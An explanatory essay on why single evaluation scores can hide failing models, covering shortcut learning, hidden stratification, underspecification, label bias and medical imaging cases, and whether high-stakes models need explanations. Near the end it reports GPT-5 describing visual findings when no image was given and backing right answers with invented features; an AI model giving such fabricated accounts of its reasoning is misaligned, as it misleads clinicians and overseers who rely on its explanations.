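# Why a Good Score Can Hide a Failing Model, and Whether High-Stakes AI Must Be Explainable

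## What a single score measures, and what it means to explain a model

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. It produces a model, which is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a scan into a diagnosis, a loan application into a credit decision, or a question into an answer. Developers usually choose between models by a single score that summarises how well each one did on a test. Hospitals, banks and public authorities often rely on the same score when they decide whether to use a model. But a model can score well by relying on features of the data that have nothing to do with the task, and such a model may fail outside the test. Many researchers, lawmakers and financial supervisors conclude that people must be able to understand a model before they trust it with medicine, money or security. Others reply that explanations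 mislead, and that better tests would protect people more.

Both camps use the words "score" and "explanation" for several different things.

### From examples to a score

MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, is a simple example of the procedure. Each image has a label, the correct digit. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to bring its outputs as close to the labels as it can. A good match on those images proves little, because a large model can store them. Developers therefore split the collection before training. They train the model on one part, the training set, and count its correct answers on the other, the test set. The best models now get about 99.87% of the MNIST test images right, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what conclusions such results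 support.

This is the holdout method, and the mathematics behind it is short. Let f be the model, and let the test set hold n cases, each an input x with its label y. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each answer, in the simplest version 1 for a wrong one and 0 for a right one. The test error is the average price:

test error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

If a right answer counts as 0 and a wrong answer as 1, the test error is the share of wrong answers. But developers want to know the expected error, the average over every case that the same source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the test error stand in for the expected error. The test cases must have had no influence on the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them for chance variation to average out.

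The condition about one fixed population matters most for a hospital or a bank, because it ties the score to a single source of cases. The holdout method gives no guarantee for a clinic with older patients or a different scanner. Keeping the test cases away from the model is also harder than it sounds. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends locking the test set in a "vault" until the very end. If a developer tests many versions and keeps the one with the lowest test error, that figure understates the true error, sometimes by a lot.

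### Why fields settled on one number

In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research had strong backing from the US defence research agency DARPA, assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. Promises of that kind went unfulfilled, funding fell, and DARPA's staff had no agreed way to tell whether anyone was making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in the late 1980s the agency responded by backing narrow, well-defined problems with public training data and judging every entrant on data that none of them had seen. Benchmarks today still have the same parts: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and test data, a metric that turns results into a number, and a public leaderboard.

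A leaderboard needs a single number because two models with different mixes of errors can't be ranked until someone reduces each mix to one figure. Engineers also want a single number, because a team that tries many small changes has to know whether each one helped, and a dozen separate measures will seldom agree. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for practitioners, has a chapter titled "Establish a single-number evaluation metric for your team to optimize".

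Ranking models by a single score has worked, up to a point. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an experiment with ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress of the 2010s. Researchers assembled a second dataset, ImageNot, to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order on both datasets. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the two are similar. A leaderboard is therefore decent evidence of which of two models is better, but poor evidence of how often either will be right on new data. That is enough for researchers comparing models, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model at all needs to know how often it will be right there. For language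 models, even the rankings have become less reliable, because developers train them on much of the internet and nobody can be sure how much test-like material each model has already seen.

### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

ADNEX is a medical model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines its results for 894 women. It uses a common cut-off, where an estimate of 10% or more counts as high risk and points towards more extensive surgery.

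| | Model: high risk | Model: low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumour | 414 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 434 |
| Benign tumour | 164 (false positives) | 296 (true negatives) | 460 |
| Total | 578 | 316 | 894 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, here 710 (414 plus 296) of 894, or 79%. Sensitivity is the share of real positives that it catches, here 414 of 434 malignant tumours, or 95%. Specificity is the share of real negatives that it correctly clears, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Sensitivity is deliberately higher than specificity. A 10% cut-off means doctors will accept up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer. A higher cut-off would spare more women with benign tumours but miss more cancers. Accuracy doesn't reflect this trade-off, because a missed cancer and a needless operation each count as one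 error. When a disease is rare, a model can reach high accuracy by clearing everybody.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. It dates back to wartime radar, where operators had to pick out targets from clutter, as Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024) note in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*. The area is the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91, so it put about 91% of the 199,640 possible pairs in the table in the right order. Because only the order counts, dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, though no woman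 would then reach the 10% cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that no AUROC value is enough to call a model useful.

The source of the test cases also matters. ADNEX's developers built it on data from 5,909 patients seen between 1999 and 2012, while the 894 women entered a later study between 2015 and 2019. Testing a model on data from a place or time that supplied none of its training data is called external validation. ADNEX still ranked these patients well, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its estimates implied. Evaluators can also score a model separately on a subgroup of the test cases, such as one hospital's patients.

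### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed to do arithmetic. His owner was Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher. Hans tapped a hoof to answer questions about sums, calendar dates, spelling and musical notes. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made a trick look unlikely, and in September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no sign of one. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a closer investigation. His co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments and published the results in German in 1907.

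Pfungst's main idea was to vary whether the questioner knew the answer. In the addition test described in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911, English edition), von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31. With numerals on cards, he was right 8% of the time when the questioner did not know the answer and 98% of the time when the questioner did. Pfungst then tested Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

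So the horse needed to see something, and Pfungst worked out what by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Questioners made both movements without meaning to. Pfungst then made them on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered fourteen.

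Hans got almost every answer right as long as the questioner knew it, but his score couldn't show that he was watching heads instead of doing arithmetic. The head movement was a spurious cue, which is an input feature that goes with the right answer in the data but has no real connection to the task. Relying on such a cue is also called shortcut learning, and a model that recognises an animal by its usual background is doing much the same thing as Hans. Pfungst's remedy is now called a stress test, which removes, swaps or alters part of the input to see whether the answer changes as it should.

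Both sides of the present dispute could cite Pfungst's work as support. Tests with questioners who did not know the answers were enough to show that Hans could not add, but they did not show what he was doing instead. Stumpf wrote in his introduction to Pfungst's book that without him the group might have shown that Hans depended on sight, but would never have learned the details.

### What people mean by an explanation

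A model is a black box when people cannot follow its workings because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished the transparency of a model's mechanism from explanations extracted afterwards.

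An inherently interpretable model is simple or constrained enough for a person to read directly, like a short list of rules. Under Lipton's strictest definition, a person must be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model's type alone doesn't determine whether it meets that standard, since an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units). Readable weights can also be misleading. In a model that predicts flu risk by adding up weighted factors, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

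A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Feature attribution assigns each input feature or pixel a share of the output, often drawn as a heat map over the image (a saliency map). Concept-based methods measure how strongly a human concept, such as stripes, pushes the model towards an answer, such as "zebra". Influence methods rank the training examples by how much each contributed to the output. All of these methods let developers keep the black box and whatever accuracy it has. The danger is that an explanation can sound right but be unfaithful, meaning it does not match what the model computed. Lipton points out that people also give unfaithful explanations, as when admissions officers credited decisions to "leadership" in explanations that disguised racial or gender discrimination.

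Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A refused borrower wants an explanation of one decision, while a bank's supervisor needs one of the whole model. Some post hoc methods explain only individual decisions. One fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near a single case, which reveals little about cases further away. Saliency maps can be even more local, because changing one pixel may produce a very different map, as Lipton warns.

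Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and many now write out their reasoning before the answer. Although this text reads like an explanation, it is itself an output and may not describe the computation behind the answer. Lipton saw an early form of this problem in a system where one model chose actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. The second model's explanations could be plausible without describing how the first model made its decisions.

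Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts and for small circuits that carry out particular steps. They can test a guess by altering the activity and seeing how the output changes. They aim to describe the mechanism behind the output, as a short rule list does, but for networks that nobody designed to be readable.

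### High stakes, and four answers

Many models don't need to be explained. The textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* mentions film recommenders, where a mistake does little harm, and systems that read addresses on envelopes, which years of experience have shown to work. A use is high-stakes when errors are serious and hard to reverse, and when they affect people who did not choose the system. Examples include planning surgery around a risk estimate and a court detaining someone because a model predicts that they will commit another crime.

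One view holds that models for such uses must come with explanations because of incompleteness, the gap between what people want from a system and what its developers have written into its objective and tests. Others would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions altogether. They cite the Rashomon effect, in which many models score about equally well on the same data but work differently, and expect at least one of those models to be readable. Sceptics of explanation answer that a patient is safer with a model that has passed demanding external validations and stress tests than with one that offers a plausible explanation. Many lawyers and supervisors argue that the person affected by a decision is entitled to reasons for it, as is the authority that must oversee it, however good the model's score.

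## How a high score can hide a failing model

Suppose two hospitals pool 10,000 chest X-rays to test a model that detects pneumonia. Hospital A, which takes in many of the region's sickest patients, supplies 1,000 images, and 900 of them show pneumonia. Hospital B supplies the other 9,000, and only 90 of those show pneumonia. Each hospital's scanner prints its own tag in the corner of the image. The model has learned to use only the tag, so it labels every image from A positive and every image from B negative.

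This example is invented, but the scores are calculated from it. The model makes no use of the lungs, yet all four of its scores look good. It catches 900 of the 990 people with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 90.9%, and clears 8,910 of the 9,010 people without it, a specificity of 98.9%. It gets 9,810 of the 10,000 images right, an accuracy of 98.1%, and its AUROC is 0.949.

A high score can hide a failing model in at least seven ways, and the tag model is an example of several of them.

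### When one answer is nearly always right

A program that answers "no" to all 10,000 images is 90.1% accurate, because 9,010 of them show no pneumonia. In general, if a share p of the cases is positive, always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 1 − p. At hospital B alone, the accuracy is 99%.

A model that does examine the lungs correctly classifies 90% of the people with pneumonia and 90% of the people without it at both hospitals. Its accuracy is 90.0%, slightly lower than that of a program that never opens the image.

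Sensitivity exposes a program that always answers "no", because the program catches none of the 990 patients. AUROC does too, since it is 0.5 for any program that gives everybody the same estimate. But when a disease is rare, even good sensitivity and specificity can be misleading. The lung model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals. At hospital A, 810 of its 820 alarms are right. At hospital B, it flags 81 of the 90 people with pneumonia, but also 891 people who don't have it, so only one alarm in twelve is right. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix is a Matrix of Confusion* (GoodScience, 2018) explains that people are misled because sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition, which the doctor doesn't know yet. A doctor who sees an alarm needs to know the chance that it is right.

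### Failures inside an average

A score is an average, so a model can do badly on a small group without lowering the score much. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied cases where nobody had labelled the group, a problem they call hidden stratification. Medical data are prone to it because labels are coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that differ in appearance, position and clinical meaning.

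One of their examples is a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test data by type. Sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures, the ones a doctor would most want help with. If the model had missed all 38 and done as well as before on the rest, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

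The team found a more worrying gap in a model for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill if untreated. The model's overall AUROC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. When the team scored the two groups separately, AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Four in five of the pneumothorax cases in the test data already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected how the model performed on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

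Not every gap of this kind matters. On X-rays of arms and legs, another model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the lower score was unlikely to harm anyone, since the disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

Finding a group is harder than scoring it once someone has named it. Radiologists can label finer categories in advance, but they will only label those they think of. They can also read through the errors, as happened with the drains, but they may not notice a pattern, especially a rare one. Software can group the test images by how the model represents them internally and look for clusters with many errors. This worked quite well on the chest X-rays, where images with drains made up 84% of the pneumothorax cases in a low-error cluster and 17% in a high-error one, but it separated very little on the arm and leg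 X-rays.

In medicine, the usual check for hidden failures is to split the test cases by attributes in the patient's record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this check misses anything about the image that the record leaves out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that the failures that matter to patients do not always match the attributes developers have.

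### Cues that training and test data share

Held-out test data can show that a model has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a cue that runs through the whole collection. If the developers shuffle the 10,000 X-rays and set 2,000 aside, the tag will go with pneumonia about as closely in those 2,000 as in the other 8,000, so the tag model will pass. That result is accurate in a narrow sense, because the model would still be right about 98% of the time on new images from these two hospitals in the same proportions.

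Training also pushes a model towards the cue. A training algorithm searches for the parameters with the lowest average error, and the tag lowers that error more than the lungs do. Suppose that a model has both the tag and the lung model's reading of each image, and that every error counts equally. At hospital B, the lung reading flags 972 images, 81 with pneumonia and 891 without. Calling them all positive would cause 891 errors, compared with 81 for calling them all negative. At hospital A, the lung reading clears 180 images, 90 with pneumonia and 90 without, so calling them all negative would cause as many errors as calling them all positive. The lowest total that any model can reach with both pieces of information is 190 errors, which the tag model reaches while ignoring the lungs.

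A model that outputs probabilities would still make some use of the lungs, because at hospital B a patient with a positive lung reading has about an 8% chance of pneumonia, compared with 0.1% for a patient with a negative one. But with a cut-off of 50%, it would miss all 90 patients with pneumonia there.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. In such data, a model that avoids the cue cannot reach the lowest error. In one real case, the cue was the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. More data from the same source would not help, because it would contain the same cue. The developers need data in which the cue does not predict the disease.

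### Models that tie on the score

In other tasks, a model can avoid the cue without lowering its score, but then the score gives developers no reason to choose it over a model that relies on the cue.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which four people report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) gives the example of finding the best equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each equation suggests that different variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only its random starting values, and got 32 different solutions with about equal test error.

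Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), who reviewed 80 papers on the subject in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, give a formal definition. With accuracy as the only measure, two models h₁ and h₂ belong to the same Rashomon set if

|accuracy(h₁) − accuracy(h₂)| ≤ ε

where ε is a difference too small to care about. Developers can add further measures, each with its own limit. The models show multiplicity if they meet all these limits but still differ by more than some threshold on another measure that matters in use.

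Two models can fit the same data and then diverge, as an epidemic forecast shows. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions match the early data, but at the peak about 30% of the population would be infectious with the ten-day infection and under 5% with the two-day infection.

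D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. On the ordinary test images, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

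The large drop in average accuracy shows that all 50 copies were fragile, and the wider spread shows that chance determined how fragile each one was. The team found similar effects in models meant for real use. They trained ten models to detect eye disease in diabetics, again changing only the random starting values. The scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. This evidence is weaker because it comes from ten models and 287 images from that camera.

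When models score equally well, the choice between them can also change an individual patient's result. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 models on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50. The models in each group differed only in their random starting values, and all but two of the 1,000 were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the share of patients or samples whose result depended on the starting values ranged from 1.2% in one group of blood-cell models to 50% in one group of breast-ultrasound models. Some of these ties probably reflect small test sets, since accuracy differed by as much as 16 points within one breast-ultrasound group, but a hospital with the same small test set would face the same uncertainty. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026)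 notes a similar problem in lending, where an applicant refused by one model may have grounds to object if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

Breiman suggested averaging many of the tied models. This makes predictions steadier and often more accurate, and Lockfisch and colleagues would add a rule that sends a case to a doctor when the models disagree. But models that agree can still be wrong, and in their experiments all 50 models in a group sometimes made the same mistake. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, compares averaging to blending contradictory causal theories that all fit the data, which rarely gives the right answer. When tied models vary a lot on a stress test, their average can do worse than the best of them. D'Amour instead recommends stating more precisely what the model must do, then checking that it does so.

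### Scores for the wrong target

Even a perfect score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Many US health systems offer extra attention from nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs, whom they select using commercial models that estimate each person's risk. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used model's estimates for patients of a large academic hospital.

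The health system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of estimated risk. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with risk estimates. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients tended to be sicker than White patients with the same estimate.

This happened because the developers wanted to find people who needed care but used cost as the label the model was trained to predict. Because Black patients have less access to care, health systems spend less on them than on White patients who are equally ill. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore underestimate their needs. To measure the effect, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups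 were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Cost had looked like an effective stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. Further tests against cost would not have revealed the problem, because the problem was in the costs themselves. The team could find it because they also had the same patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, so they could compare the model's estimates directly with illness.

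### What selection rewards

When developers keep the best scorer among many versions, they select for anything that raises the score, including luck. Suppose a developer scores 50 models on 1,000 cases, and each model has a true accuracy of 90%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If the models err independently, the best of the 50 will on average score about 92%, though it is no better than the others. The effect also appeared in experiments by Lockfisch and colleagues, where models that did well on the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions, often did worse on the test set. The version whose settings the team had tuned was no better than the versions that differed from it only by chance.

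A fresh test set removes the effect of luck, but not of a cue it shares with the training data. If a developer is choosing between the tag model and the lung model, the tag model scores higher on both accuracy (98.1% to 90.0%) and AUROC (0.949 to 0.90, treating the lung model's output as a plain yes or no). It would score higher again on a new sample from the same two hospitals. The more versions the developer tries, the more likely it is that one of them relies on a cue like the tag, and that version will score highest.

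Even when no version of a model scores higher by using a cue, choosing by score can still fail to favour the sound version. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a sentence that follows from another tends to share many of its words, so counting shared words is a useful shortcut. All 100 versions scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the standard tests. The team then gave them a test in which shared words no longer indicated the answer. A version's rank on the standard test had almost no relationship to its rank on the new one (a correlation of 0.07), so picking the top scorer would have been about as useful as picking at random.

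### One try per question

A language model's score usually comes from a single try at each question. One try is enough for a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, but language models usually include some randomness and may answer the same question differently each time. A small change of wording can also change the answer.

A model's score on a single try doesn't show how consistent it is. Suppose one model always gets the same 97% of questions right and the other 3% wrong, while another has a 97% chance of getting any question right each time it is asked. Both score 97% on average on a single try. If a model must answer a question correctly four times in a row to get credit, the consistent model still scores 97%, while the erratic one falls to 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. Users can learn which questions to avoid asking the consistent model, but that precaution wouldn't work with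 the erratic one, which could get any question wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in current systems. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

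The team deliberately started from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these figures don't give the error rate for easy questions in general. But they show that the best models could answer every family of questions at least some of the time, and that the single-try score hid how often they would get a question wrong. Asking each question several times is a way to measure this.

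### Which numbers would have exposed the tag model

A careful buyer might distrust accuracy and ask for the F1 score, which people often recommend when one class is rare. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The tag model's precision is 90%, since 900 of its 1,000 alarms are right, and its F1 is 0.905. The lung model's F1 is 0.64. On the pooled data, switching to F1 would favor the wrong model even more.

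The buyer could then split the results by hospital and ask how the model does at a third. That hospital's images have no tag, 10% of its patients have pneumonia, and the model classifies every image as negative.

| Tag model | Pooled data | Hospital A | Hospital B | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Specificity | 98.9% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
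| F1 | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.949 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

AUROC shows the model's failure within each hospital but not on the pooled data. It is calculated from pairs of one person with pneumonia and one without, and the pooled data contain 8,919,900 such pairs. In about 90% of them, the person with pneumonia is from hospital A and the other is from hospital B, and the tag model ranks all of these pairs correctly. In nearly all the remaining pairs, both people are from the same hospital, so the model gives them the same estimate and gets half a point, the average score for guessing. The pooled AUROC therefore mostly measures how well the model can tell the two hospitals apart.

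A buyer who still judges the model by accuracy would miss the problem even after splitting the data, because accuracy is 90% at hospital A and 99% at hospital B. The buyer would also miss it in external validation. At the third hospital, the lung model and the tag model would both have an accuracy of 90%, but the lung model would find nine in ten of the patients with pneumonia and the tag model would find none. Sensitivity and AUROC show this difference.

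No other scoring formula would have revealed the tag model's flaw on the pooled test. A competent model that reads lungs could happen to make the same 190 mistakes, and every score computed from the answers and labels alone would then be identical for the two models. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs more information, such as the hospital each image came from, data from elsewhere, or the same images with the tag removed.

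External validation requires the least foresight, because the evaluator needn't have a particular cue in mind, but it works only if the new hospital lacks the cue. Suppose the tag had marked a portable scanner, which staff wheel to the beds of the sickest patients in all three hospitals. The model could then have scored well at each of them, and splitting the results by hospital would not have exposed the problem. Better metrics can expose a program that always answers "no", or a language model that is right only some of the time, but to catch a model that relies on the scanner's tag, someone first has to suspect the scanner.

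## Cases in which high-scoring models relied on the wrong cues

A real case closely resembles the invented example of hospitals A and B. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on pooled X-rays from two institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data.

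After external validation revealed the drop, the team looked for the cause and found that a network could identify the institution from the image more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that ranked each image only by its institution's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test, so a model could get much of the original score without examining the lungs. The pneumonia network had probably learned something about the disease too, since its external AUROC of 0.815 is well above chance.

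### Scanners, markers and file sizes

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found a similar fault without using data from another hospital. Their model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The same images also revealed which scanner had produced them (AUROC 1.00) and, less reliably, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). The team then built test sets that balanced other variables between patients with and without fractures. AUROC fell to 0.67 when they balanced patient traits such as age, and to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance, when they also balanced hospital variables such as scanner and order priority.

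During the pandemic, many developers trained models on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports that models trained this way had an almost perfect AUROC on held-out images from the same sources, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the picture, and tests with edited images helped confirm that such features affected the output. Other researchers covered the lungs in X-rays and found that some COVID-19 models did just as well.

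A model may rely on cues in an image's file properties rather than in the picture itself. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a popular collection of children's chest X-rays, using only file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. Within the training images, the classifier identified pneumonia with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.992. On the collection's official test images, it scored 0.496, about the same as guessing.

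Some published studies pool all the images and split them again at random, which puts the file cue in both the training and test images. But the experiment doesn't show that any particular published model used the cue. When Vangala and colleagues trained eight standard image models using the official split, AUROC on the test images ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, so the models had learned something that carried over to those images. Their specificity was still poor, at 56% to 67%.

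A score can mislead even without a spurious cue if the test data overlaps with the training data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) compared six models that classify brain tumours on MRI scans. Their accuracies were nearly tied, from 94.5% to 95.6%, but 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. On test images with no duplicates and no patients in common with the training data, accuracy was 90.3% to 91.7%. On scans from a separate collection, it ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. Memorisation had raised the original scores, which did not show which models would perform well on new data.

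### Diagnosing illness from silence

Researchers hope to detect dementia, depression and Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus, a widely used dementia collection. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) took that result as a warning and audited five other clinical speech collections in *All I Hear is Noise?*.

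They trained the same kind of classifier on full recordings, on the first second only, and on the stretches that speech-detection software marked as containing no speech. They repeated this with three sets of acoustic features, with and without noise removal. If the classifier relied on how people speak, silence should have been much less useful than speech.

Classifiers meant to detect disorders from speech often scored well on silence alone. On TORGO, a collection of recordings from speakers with and without dysarthria (a disorder of the muscles used in speech), a classifier using features from a pretrained speech model had an F1 of 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings. (F1 scores here are averaged over the classes, weighted by class size.) Another collection included only people who stutter, with no healthy speakers for comparison, so researchers used the classifier to identify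 the recording site instead, and it had an F1 of 0.89 on silence. One of the two Parkinson's collections was a clear exception, with an F1 of 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on full recordings.

These results vary in strength. TORGO has only 15 speakers, and the team kept about a fifth of them for testing, so the scores depend on the voices of about three people. The depression results are even weaker. Silence did about as well as full recordings with two of the three feature sets, but this may be because the classifier had learned little from either. Only 66 of the 275 people in that collection were depressed, so a program that labeled everyone "not depressed" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66, and several of the reported scores are close to that.

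For TORGO, Jouaiti and Ma also used Shapley values, a form of feature attribution, and found that the most important features were measures of loudness, which depend on the microphone's position and settings as well as on the speaker. When they equalised the loudness of the recordings and trained again, F1 hardly changed, but measures more closely related to the sound of speech now mattered most. Attribution had revealed a suspicious cue that the score gave no reason to look for, although the silence test had already suggested a problem.

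### Answering questions about missing images

For general-purpose models that accept both text and images, an even simpler test is to leave out the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short description of a patient with one or more images.

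Without the images, GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model, still answered 67.56% of the NEJM questions correctly, down from 80.89%, and 82.91% of the JAMA questions, down from 86.59%. This alone doesn't prove a fault, because a good doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from the description too. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text.

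The team therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many ask for little more than the diagnosis. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.71% without it, while random guessing among five options would get 20%. GPT-4o, an older model, got only 3.4% right without the image because it often declined to answer. Declining was the sensible response, but the benchmark counted it as an error.

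Without the images, GPT-5's advantage over guessing seems to have come from the particular set of answer options. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, its accuracy without images fell to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, it fell to exactly 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Either the right option tends to stand out in the original set, or the same question was in the training data. The questions are available online, and the team could not rule out memorisation. With the image present, replacing the wrong options raised accuracy to 90.9%, as one would expect if the model was using the image to reject implausible answers.

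In another test, the team replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored images would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 often responded to the new image. The team acknowledges that some of the remaining errors may have come from harder images, since the replacements differed in how clearly they showed the disease.

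When the team checked the models' reasoning by hand, they found right answers supported by wrong logic and by features that weren't in the image. In some examples, GPT-5 described visual findings when there was no image. Some of these came from asking the model to justify an answer it had already given. The examples show that a model can invent a convincing explanation, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

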